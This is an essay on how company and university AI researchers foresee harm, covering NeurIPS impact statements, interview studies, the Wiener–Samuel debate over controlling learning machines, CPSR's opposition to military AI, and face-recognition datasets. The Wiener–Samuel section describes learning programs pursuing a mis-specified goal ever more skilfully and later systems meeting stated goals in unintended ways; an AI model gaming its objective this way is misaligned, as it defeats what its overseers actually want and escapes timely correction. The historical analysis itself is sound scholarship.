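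Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, explain that reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and that flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic data.

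Prunkl and colleagues also note that authors submit to a conference after they have finished the research. Someone who discovers a serious harm then can add a warning or withdraw the paper, but it is too late to redesign the study. The statements are therefore better evidence of what researchers were willing to disclose than of what they foresaw while they could still change the research.

### Who declined to answer

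*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. University researchers alone wrote 1,163 of the papers (61%), company researchers alone wrote 122 (6%), and mixed teams wrote 613 (32%). Five out of six of the 735 papers with company authors therefore also had university authors. Nobody outside a mixed team knows who wrote its impact statement, so a clean comparison between companies and universities can include only 122 company papers.

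Some authors opted out, for example by writing only "Not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was a real attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which were opt-outs. They counted 185, about 10% of all papers.

| Group | Papers | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| University authors only | 1,163 | 11% |
| Company authors only | 122 | 7% |
| Both | 613 | 9% |
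| Theory | 195 | 25% |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% |
| Applications | 283 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% |

Company authors seem more willing to answer than university authors, but the difference could easily be chance. Eight company papers opted out. The published percentages and the total of 185 imply that 123 or 124 university papers did. Taking 124, the opt-out rates are *p*₁ = 124/1,163 = 0.107 for universities and *p*₂ = 8/122 = 0.066 for companies, and the rate for both groups together is *p* = 132/1,285 = 0.103. The standard test divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

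z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/1,163 + 1/122)] = 0.041 / 0.029 ≈ 1.4

If company and university authors were equally likely to opt out, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 16% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they treat a difference as more than chance. At the combined rate, the expected number of company opt-outs is 12 or 13, four or five more than the actual eight. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 of the short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Classifying a few company papers differently could close or widen the gap.

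Subject area matters much more. The same test applied to theory and applications papers gives a z of nearly 8, which chance would almost never produce. Subject area could also explain the gap between companies and universities. Suppose that company and university authors both opt out for 25% of theoretical papers and 2% of applied ones. If 40% of university papers and 22% of company papers are theoretical, universities will have an opt-out rate of 11% and companies 7%, the same rates as in the table. Ashurst and colleagues give opt-out rates by employer and by subject but not by both together, so their results cannot rule this out.

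The length of the statements follows a similar pattern. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with little difference between companies and universities. Statements in theory papers averaged 117 words, and those in papers on the social aspects of machine learning averaged 211. Statements averaged 182 words in papers with only American affiliations and 135 in papers with only Chinese affiliations, perhaps partly because everyone had to write in English.

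### What authors wrote

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper's credits name the people who worked on the threat analysis, the fairness analysis and the impact statement, and for some of them it was their main contribution. A doctoral student working with one adviser could hardly match that. The statement shows how much a company can write about harm when it assigns people to the task, but it is a poor guide to what companies usually do. It alone raised the average for all 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340. The paper also won one of the conference's best paper awards, so discussing harm frankly need not count against a strong paper.

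Most authors said more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted words similar in meaning to "positive" and found an average of 4.6 per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative". Words similar to "strength" appeared 1.3 times on average and words similar to "limitation" 0.6 times. This measure is crude, as they acknowledge. An author who writes that a method could help doctors detect cancer describes a benefit without using any word on the list. They give these counts only for all papers together, so the counts don't show whether company or university authors were franker. Company and university authors wrote about much the same topics, and privacy, bias, robustness and safety were among the most common.

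Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents by theme. The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of statements and is mainly a technical virtue. Bias appeared in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and work and jobs in 6%. About 10% of authors mentioned when the effects might occur, and they rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate effects from distant ones.

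Many authors named a general danger that would apply to thousands of other papers. One team wrote that any reinforcement learning method, which trains a system by rewarding it, might have military uses. Such a remark is too vague to count as anticipating a harm. Others were more precise. Another team, writing about software for planning the work of community health workers, warned that a worker's data-entry error could lead to a wrong recommendation and that the software might encourage employers to replace workers with automated calls and texts. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements were this specific, or compare company authors with university authors.

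Before the statements were public, Prunkl and colleagues listed four possible benefits of requiring them: better anticipation of harm, action to prevent it, more reflection by researchers, and better coordination among them. Ashurst and colleagues later found evidence of reflection and coordination, but reported none for anticipation or action. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers. Most of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Only 16% sought outside help.

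### Statements and ethics reviews after 2020

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021. Authors instead filled in a checklist that included whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers encouraged this discussion but did not require it. It now counted toward the page limit, though they allowed an extra page. They also gave authors ethics guidelines with examples of harms to consider, and said they could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

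*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found discussions in 768 of them, or 33%. The true share may be higher, because authors could have used other words. The team read 12 of the 1,566 papers that the search had passed over and found no missed discussions, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. At that rate, nearly half of all papers would have discussed their effects on society. Even so, many authors evidently stopped writing about these effects once they had the choice.

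Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the discussions closely. Although the guidelines asked about negative effects, 36% of the authors wrote about positive ones, and a few wrote only about those. In 14% of the discussions, authors attributed possible harm to malicious users, such as people making fake videos. In 18%, they warned against applying the method in the wrong setting. Only 26 authors (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five (2%) had put one into practice. One of those five was worried about the energy needed to train large models and developed a method that needs much less computing.

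Authors often left it to others to prevent harm. Some told practitioners to take care, without saying how. Others wrote that their paper shared the known problems of its field and added no new ones, or left the matter to future research. Liu and colleagues worry that writing such statements may strengthen researchers' belief that harm is beyond their control.

The conference's ethics reviewers were often more specific. One pointed out that marketers and police would want a paper's method for identifying people from a few of their decisions. Another warned that racists could use a voice conversion tool to harass people. The 96 published reviews, which cover 50 papers, mostly concern such issues, including bias, privacy and questionable datasets. About a fifth concern procedure, such as missing evidence that an oversight board had approved a study.

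The reviewers mostly asked for more discussion, recommending additions in 67% of the reviews and removals in 6%. Authors replied to 56 reviews, and each time accepted at least some of the advice. One team agreed to stop using a dataset of 80 million small images, which it said it had chosen only because an earlier paper had used it. But authors had already seen their scores when the ethics reviews arrived, and nobody checked whether they made the promised changes unless acceptance depended on them.

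The published reviews are also a biased sample. Ethics reviewers examined another 215 papers that the conference rejected, and those reviews remain private. Any paper rejected for its likely harm would be among those 215, so the public record probably understates what ethics review achieved. Readers also cannot tell from it whether company or university papers fared worse.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) lists ICML among the conferences that followed NeurIPS in introducing such requirements. In 2024 the organisers of FAccT encouraged even researchers who study the ethics of computing to describe the harm their own work might do.

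### What university researchers say

Researchers write impact statements at the end of a project, so learning what they do earlier requires asking them. In one study, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 university computer scientists, ten of them professors and ten doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. All 20 thought researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so routinely. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

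Eighteen of the researchers said their own work had led to unintended consequences during testing or after release. One had put a demonstration online to accompany a paper, expecting few people to try it. Members of the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to expose its faults, and the researcher spent nights fixing the software and answering critics. Others changed or abandoned a project after a problem emerged. In nearly all these accounts, the researchers reacted to a harm they had not predicted.

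One reason was that the researchers did not know how to predict harm. None had used existing tools for this, such as packs of cards with questions about who might suffer from a technology. Several relied on their institutional review board, although these boards do not consider a project's wider effects on society. Students expected their advisers to spot problems, while some professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students. This arrangement sometimes worked. One student recalled an adviser turning down an idea because people could use it to cause harm.

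The other main reason was pressure to publish. Interviewees saw thinking about consequences as extra work that would delay a paper without making it more likely to be accepted. A professor who studies how people use computers said that AI researchers can go from starting a project to having a written paper in three months. Some interviewees also thought their work was too preliminary or too well-intentioned to do much harm.

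Two researchers discovered harms in their work only after their papers had been published. They wanted to warn readers but said they could not revise the papers without retracting them or adding a substantial new contribution.

Do and colleagues suspect that university researchers have less incentive than companies to look for harm, because they do not expect their work to reach many people soon and are less likely to face a public backlash. Do and colleagues could not test this because they did not interview a comparison group of company researchers.

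### What company researchers say

Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies in the summer of 2023. All had published at academic conferences or in journals, so they resemble university researchers more than most company employees do. The interviews suggest that four factors affect whether such researchers deal with possible harm.

The most important difference is company researchers' relationship with product teams, who turn research into something the company sells. Many interviewees believed that research affects society only when it becomes part of a product. This belief gave them a reason to look for harm, one that the university researchers lacked. One company interviewee had given little thought to harm while the team's work was theoretical, but began asking what could go wrong once the systems went into products. Even then, interviewees often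 thought only about existing customers and overlooked other people the product might affect.

But company researchers often did not know when or how a product team would use their work. One, who worked on making mobile apps accessible, said that non-disclosure agreements between teams kept researchers from learning whether a product would include their research. Another wanted to attend early product meetings to point out possible harms. With little information or control, many concluded that product teams should take responsibility.

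The second factor is a company culture that values innovation and speed. A junior researcher working on software that swaps faces in images worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but said nothing because the manager was so excited about the project. The company therefore could not act on a harm that one of its researchers had foreseen. Another interviewee said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues reluctant to raise problems with their managers.

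Speaking up did not always help. One team disregarded the research group's guidelines when it built facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers. Another interviewee had worked on AI models that write image descriptions. By the time the researchers published a paper on the models' limitations, the product team had put the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

The third factor is misunderstanding. All but two of the interviewees confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. When asked about harm to society, for instance, one described protecting the privacy of the team's participants. Others thought that their field was too theoretical to do harm, or that regulators would deal with any danger. A computational biologist could think only of biological weapons, and trusted the government to notice anyone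 making them. After working through a list of questions about possible effects, the biologist identified ways people could accidentally misuse the research.

The last factor is a lack of organised support. One researcher's team held formal brainstorming sessions about the benefits of its projects and recorded the results, but discussed harms only if somebody mentioned them. Some companies had begun to involve lawyers and compliance staff before releasing research. Interviewees found meetings with them useful but struggled with the legal vocabulary, and one wished the meetings had taken place earlier.

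Deng, Barocas and Vaughan turned their list of questions into a form and asked 15 research interns at a large technology company to apply it to their current projects. The interns took 81 minutes on average, no more than many NeurIPS authors had spent on their statements. One had assumed that a technology to assist blind people could do no harm, but then identified several unintended consequences and planned to change the design. Twelve of the 15 agreed that the exercise had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the harm their research might do. This suggests that researchers sometimes fail to foresee harms because they don't know what to ask. However, the trial had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the predicted harms were realistic. Eight interns would not commit to using the form again, many of them because it was too long.

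### How far the two groups can be compared

Company and university researchers described many of the same habits. University researchers tended to think about harm when a grant application, review board or conference required it, and 16 of the 25 company researchers said they started on a conference's impact statement only near the deadline. Both groups also tended to leave thinking about harm to others, company researchers to product teams and university researchers to review boards, advisers or whoever might later use their work.

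Deng, Barocas and Vaughan point out that researchers at both companies and universities fear that admitting to possible harm will make it harder to publish. Company researchers may also risk their jobs if what they say conflicts with their employer's interests. But they are more likely to have a product launch that makes them think about harm, whereas a professor may never learn that anyone has adopted their research.

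These comparisons are tentative because the two groups overlap in experience. All the university researchers had worked in industry, which may have given them companies' habits or made them more alert to harm than colleagues who had never left a university. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities. Two of the 25 company researchers had since become professors. Only nine of the university researchers worked mainly in AI. Do and colleagues chose people whose research could lead to systems for the public, so the study provides little evidence about theorists.

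Neither team chose its interviewees at random, so "all but two of 25" is not an estimate of how common a misunderstanding is among company researchers. The teams also asked different questions, and employees may not have spoken freely about their own companies. Above all, both studies rely on what people remember and choose to report. How often researchers say they think about harm does not show how accurately they predict it.

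### Evidence from 161 studies of company practice

A much larger body of research shows that most of the company findings apply beyond those 25 people. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that more than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This pattern held from 2019 to 2025. Teams doing this work were short of staff, time and money, which start-ups found even harder to spare than large companies did. More than 120 papers also reported that even people assigned to this work lacked the necessary training. In one study, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

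The review gives a more encouraging picture of organised support than the interviews do. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often described company staff who had never tested a system for bias, or had done so only after a public complaint. Since 2023, studies have more often found regular testing, dedicated jobs and attempts to assess bias while a team is still defining the problem. For one of these studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Some companies now include documenting this work in employees' performance targets. Customers and regulators help explain the change, since staff found it easier to get resources when they could cite a customer's demand or a legal requirement.

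The review is a limited check on the interviews. Wesley Deng, Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan took part in both projects, and all nine people who wrote the review had also written papers that qualified for it. It counts papers, not companies, so a few large firms may appear many times. About 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia. Most used interviews, while just three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments, so the apparent progress could partly reflect staff becoming better at describing what their employers want to hear. The review also left out studies that covered only academic researchers, so it cannot show whether universities have improved as much.

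It also doesn't directly test the finding about researchers and product teams, because most of its studies concern the people who build products. It is still relevant, because company researchers hand responsibility to these people. In several studies, staff said they had to check for bias or privacy problems on a schedule set by the people developing the model or product, which left time for only a superficial test.

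## IBM in 1960 and Xerox PARC in the 1980s

Published disputes record what people argued before anyone knew who was right, whereas interviews depend on memory. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned in *Science* that people could lose control of machines that learn. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied there that this could not happen. The positions were nearly reversed in the 1980s, when researchers at a company laboratory, the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), helped lead the opposition to military AI projects that many university computer scientists welcomed.

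### Wiener's warning

Wiener relied on a program that Samuel had written at IBM to play checkers. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which appeared in IBM's own journal in 1959, explains how it worked. The program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measures a feature of the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The program picked the move that would lead to the best score if its opponent always chose the most damaging reply. It improved by storing positions and adjusting the weights, and after eight or ten hours of play it could beat Samuel.

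Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took this as proof that machines can surpass their designers in ways the designers do not foresee. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who reacts slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. An off switch is not enough either, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who does not know this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot sense where the limbs are and so falls over.

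The other half of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" while destroying the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

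Wiener's two points are much stronger together, because serious harm requires both a badly chosen goal and a machine too fast for anyone to correct in time. The bottle factory is therefore a poor example. In Wiener's telling, the owner should have stopped production six months earlier, so there was ample time to look in the warehouse. A missile launch is a better example because it is both fast and irreversible. Wiener explained precisely how a harm could come about, but wrote only that learning machines might well come to control such launches, without naming a project or a date.

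### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* four months later. According to the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

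Some researchers were happy to accept the second alternative. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology considered people no less determinate than computers.

The larger problem with Samuel's reply is that Wiener's main argument does not require a machine to have a will, and the bottle factory has none. Wiener told stories about magic mostly because the magic in them grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Samuel's reading had some basis, however, because two of Wiener's other comparisons do suggest a will. He mentioned the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, which has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees it, and he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate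 their masters.

Samuel's 1959 paper contains a good test of both arguments. Samuel points out that reversing one sign in the scoring formula makes the program count losing pieces as an advantage and play "give-away" checkers. With practice, it can only get better at giving its pieces away. Samuel could fairly reply that the programmer put the wrong sign in. But the result is also what Wiener feared, a machine that pursues the wrong goal more and more skilfully. In checkers, the mistake loses a game, and anyone watching would notice it.

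Samuel met a subtler case in practice. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so once the program had stored those positions, every available move led to a winning score. The scores did not distinguish a move that finished the game from one that wasted time. Samuel solved this by shrinking each score slightly for every move between it and the current position. If a win counts as 100 and each move takes off one point, a win three moves away is worth 97 and a win nine moves away is worth 91, so the program takes the quicker one. When it is losing, the same rule makes it delay, because a loss nine moves away scores −91 and a loss three moves away scores −97. Samuel reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

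So Samuel, who knew the program best, had at first left out part of what he wanted from it, and he found this out by watching it play. He was right that the fault lay in the instructions, as it would in many later systems that learned to meet their stated goals in unintended ways. But tracing a fault to the programmer afterwards does not show that the programmer could have foreseen it. Wiener, for his part, did not show how often such faults would go unnoticed until they did serious harm.

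Both the company laboratory and the university deserve credit for this early foresight. IBM's researcher built the program, found its faults and published them. Wiener, the professor, had no such program but saw what similar faults could do outside a game. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which he finished in 1963, he was slightly more cautious about the program, writing that it "learns, or at least appears to learn". He still used it to ask whether a creator could lose a game to its own creature.

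### Whether the view came from IBM

IBM had commercial reasons to like Samuel's position. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a university in Taiwan, quotes Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, which says that stockholders complained about money wasted on games and sales executives feared that customers would find intelligent machines too threatening to buy. IBM responded with a sales campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what people told it to. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in sounds much like that campaign. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) adds that an internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

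That resemblance does not show that IBM influenced what Samuel wrote. The company had also profited from the opposite impression. Before an early demonstration of the checkers program, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., predicted that the demonstration would raise the share price by 15 points, and it did. Samuel had worked on machine learning in his spare time, so IBM is unlikely to have ordered him to defend it as a product.

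Samuel (1962) repeated his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing from IBM that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1964, as a consultant to IBM's director of research, he told Burck that machines would eventually modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. His one exception was a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

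Samuel's writing after he left IBM is better evidence. He moved to Stanford University, where in March 1981 he filed comments on an article Wiener had written in 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised that article as level-headed but accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel no longer worked for a company that sold computers, yet his opinion of Wiener's warning was, if anything, more negative than before.

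Samuel was also willing to change his mind. A year earlier, in a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he had called two basic assumptions of his work untenable. He most likely believed what he wrote in 1960. But he may have formed that belief at IBM, where he had spent many years among people who shared it, and a company can also get opinions it likes by hiring people who already hold them.

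Samuel's verdict on Wiener was premature in any case. He pointed to the good that computers had done, but Wiener had warned about putting learning machines in control of fast, irreversible actions, and by 1981 hardly anyone had done that. Samuel, who thought Wiener later became too alarmed, was fairer about his 1952 article. Wiener had been too relaxed then, believing that computers would always be far less complex than the brain, and Samuel noted that progress in electronics had made this belief out of date.

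University researchers in the 1960s did not share a single view either. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he told Burck in 1964 that he stood by the prediction. That did not happen until 1997, when an IBM machine beat the champion. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within 30 years. Burck presents both men as optimists about what machines could do and mentions no warning from either about harm.

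The warnings it does report came from others. David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, feared that military computers would react before the people nominally in charge could make a judgement. Burck thought they had a valid point but objected that they argued "from supposition and extrapolation" and not from experience. Joseph Weizenbaum, another critic at MIT, later saw firsthand how people responded to a program he had written.

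### Why PARC was a good place to object

In October 1981, seven months after Samuel filed his comments, researchers from PARC and nearby Stanford began discussing the danger that Johnson and Kobler had described. According to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, records* (2025), their discussion group began that month on PARC's internal message system. The group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation in 1983. Its warnings therefore belong to neither companies nor universities alone, though it started in a company laboratory.

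The source of research money helps explain why. According to the National Research Council, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for most AI research in the United States from the 1960s to the 1990s. It had made MIT, Carnegie and Stanford the field's leading centers. A professor who objected to military AI was objecting to the main funder of their colleagues and students. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history based on archives and interviews with seven of the group's leading figures, reports that computer scientists knew PARC as a place to work without pressure to apply for DARPA money. Severo Ornstein, who helped found the group there, had worked on SAGE, a computerized air defense system.

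PARC's managers neither supported the group nor threatened its members. Members elsewhere had less protection. Some lost professional opportunities because the military funded so much of computer science. A major computing conference refused the group a booth. In a similar local group, people who worked on defence contracts risked losing their security clearances.

Xerox's tolerance probably had limits that CPSR never tested. The group criticised weapons systems, while Xerox mainly sold copiers, so the criticism did little harm to its business. The people free to object were highly skilled researchers whom employers wanted to keep, and CPSR presented its work as a matter of professional conscience, not a labour dispute. Finn and DuPont contrast this with Silicon Valley's chip factories, where many workers were immigrant women exposed to toxic chemicals and companies fired people who tried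 to organise unions.

Researchers at PARC did not agree about military AI. Mark Stefik, another researcher there, publicly supported the DARPA program that CPSR opposed. The laboratory let its researchers disagree about the program, which did not fund the salaries of either side.

### The argument about software errors

CPSR's main targets were two programs that began in 1983. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to develop an automatic defence against Soviet missiles. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative funded AI research with three planned military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle group. The defence initiative cost $22 billion over eight years, and the computing initiative about $1 billion over ten.

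Members debated whether to call these projects wrong or unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, favoured technical arguments because its members could speak about computers with special authority. The case against missile defence went roughly as follows. Software of this size would contain errors. Engineers find errors by running a program in the conditions it has to handle, but nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test. A real attacker would also look for a method the designers had not expected. The first true test would therefore be the war itself, with no chance to correct the program afterwards.

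CPSR's argument is very strong against Reagan's promise to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. If a defence stopped 90% of 1,000 warheads, the remaining 100 could still destroy the country's main cities. But that defence would save many lives, and an enemy might hesitate to attack at all. The argument is weaker against a modest system meant to make an attack less attractive, because CPSR did not estimate how often the software would fail.

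Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman argued against the Strategic Computing Initiative in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, writing that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They concluded that people should not let them make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had made much the same point in Burck's article 20 years earlier, saying that people can count on a computer to handle only the situations its programmer anticipated.

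Supporters saw the initiative mainly as a chance to transform computer science for a generation. Its DARPA managers had funded basic research before, and according to Finn and DuPont, they included the military applications partly to satisfy generals and Congress. If so, opposing the program meant giving up useful research to stop military uses that might never come. CPSR worried that a field so dependent on military money would come to choose its research problems to suit the military.

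The most prominent critic of the missile defence software was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada. He resigned from an official panel advising the missile program in 1985, writing that the program's goals "cannot be attained". He also described colleagues dazzled by the money and delighted by the endless technical problems that an impossible goal would create. CPSR circulated his reports. Parnas did not share all of the group's objections to military computing, which made his agreement about the software more persuasive.

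Nobody ever tested the prediction, because the United States did not build the shield Reagan had described and the Soviet Union did not attack. High costs and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain why the projects faded, so it is hard to say what CPSR's argument contributed. The group lost much of its audience when the Cold War ended. Its paying membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988 and 1989, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995.

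The argument did help to change a smaller project, in the clearest case of an institution acting on one of CPSR's warnings. When the FBI planned to expand its national crime database, CPSR objected that the system threatened privacy and was so unreliable that it might wrongly flag innocent people. The FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements, including those of people not charged with any crime. Eric Roberts, CPSR's president, recalled that the group's 1988 report had received public credit for this decision.

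In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group concerned with liberty online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties. The gift probably saved CPSR from financial collapse, but it troubled founding members such as Ornstein and Terry Winograd of Stanford. They thought CPSR was moving into legal questions on which computer scientists had no special knowledge. CPSR later helped found the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and it dissolved in 2013.

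### Privacy research at PARC and in Cambridge

CPSR's founders had mostly criticised other people's systems, but PARC researchers also looked for harm in their own inventions. Mark Weiser, who headed PARC's computer science laboratory, wanted to replace the desktop computer with hundreds of small, linked devices in every room, an idea he called ubiquitous computing. When he introduced it to a wide public in *Scientific American* in 1991, he named privacy as perhaps the most important social problem it would create. Devices that sense who is nearby could inform employers, officials and marketers about people's movements, and a single device that had been tampered with could record everything said in a room. He recommended building in encryption from the start.

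Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but colleagues or managers with access can still look at it. Victoria Bellotti and Abigail Sellen took up this problem in 1993 at Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England, where researchers had connected their own offices with cameras, microphones and screens. In an ordinary room, people can usually see who is watching them and behave accordingly, but a video link doesn't show them who is watching.

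Bellotti and Sellen proposed that designers ask about four things: what information the system captures, what it does with the information, who can access it, and for what purpose. For each, designers should check what feedback and control the system gives people. In the laboratory's common room, for example, a screen next to the camera let people see that they were in view.

This work meets a strict standard for anticipating harm. The researchers identified specific dangers long before most people carried a networked camera, and they changed a system they used themselves. But their position was unusually favourable. The people on camera were colleagues who understood the equipment and could complain directly to its designers. Xerox also had no large business in such devices, so a frank paper about their dangers did not threaten its sales.

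### What sheltered these laboratories

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), Xerox did not tie PARC's work to its existing product lines, and managers did not assign projects. A researcher with an idea had to persuade colleagues to join in. One invention, the laser printer, earned enough to repay everything Xerox invested in PARC during its first decade, though nobody could have known that when the company opened the laboratory in 1970.

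The same distance made it hard for PARC to get Xerox to act. In 1972 a government laboratory asked for bids on five laser printers. Xerox declined to bid because it might have lost $150,000 on repairs over the life of the contract, although early evidence suggested the printers would wear more slowly than the copiers PARC had based them on. Two years later, a Xerox committee was leaning toward a rival printing technology. It chose the laser printer after PARC's founder flew two executives across the country overnight to see it, but more delays followed. PARC's researchers struggled to interest managers in a profitable invention, so they could hardly expect a quick response to a warning about privacy.

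Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had the same kind of shelter, with about 25,000 employees to PARC's 350. AT&T's regulated monopoly brought in a steady income, so the company could wait years for research to pay off. A 1956 legal settlement also largely confined AT&T to the telephone business. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, was free to write about chess-playing machines that AT&T had no plan to sell. In 1953 he brought in two young academics, Minsky and John McCarthy, who became founders of AI. The National Research Council credits researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM with giving the two credibility they might otherwise have lacked.

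This protection depended on market power, and it weakened after the government broke up AT&T in 1984 and as Xerox faced growing competition in copiers. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh describe a wider retreat from scientific research by large American firms since the 1980s. Firms had built big laboratories partly because universities did little research they could use and because competition law made it risky to buy rivals. Later, universities produced more useful science, start-ups turned some of it into products, and the law allowed more acquisitions. Companies could then buy ideas they once had to develop themselves, while competition and narrower business plans made open-ended research harder to justify.

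Arora and colleagues mainly regret the effect of companies' retreat from research on innovation, because universities rarely turn an idea into a working product. The retreat also left fewer places where researchers could study a technology closely without depending on its sales. AI researchers who moved to universities did not fully regain that freedom, because DARPA remained the field's main American funder through the 1990s.

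## Face recognition and the discovery of its errors

Military and intelligence agencies also paid for much of the early work on face recognition, software that identifies people from photographs. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) traces it to 1964, when Woodrow Bledsoe used money from an undisclosed intelligence agency to write a program that compared a suspect's photograph with a book of mugshots. It could process about 40 pictures an hour. Universities and companies developed the technology further, and both collected millions of faces without asking permission.

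### Where the faces came from

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 sets of face images created between 1976 and 2019, which together hold 145 million images of nearly 18 million people. Early researchers usually photographed volunteers. The American government spent $6.5 million on 15 photography sessions between 1993 and 1996 for a set called FERET, which grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Papers from this period often state that the subjects had consented.

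Researchers obtained consent less often after 2007, when the University of Massachusetts dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild showed that they could collect more than 13,000 varied pictures from the web at little cost. In 2014 Facebook trained a system called DeepFace on four million of its users' photographs. DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, close to human performance, and other researchers concluded that they needed far more data. New datasets averaged about 46,000 images between 2007 and 2014, and 2.6 million afterwards.

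Four sets later drew particular criticism.

| Set | Who built it | Source of the images | Size | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwash | Stanford | Livestream from a San Francisco café | About 12,000 images | 2019 |
| Duke MTMC | Duke, with an Italian university | Eight cameras on Duke's campus in 2014 | Over 2 million frames of 2,000 students | 2019 |
| MegaFace | University of Washington | Flickr, a photo-sharing site | 1 million images | By 2021 |
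| MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft | The web | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | 2019 |

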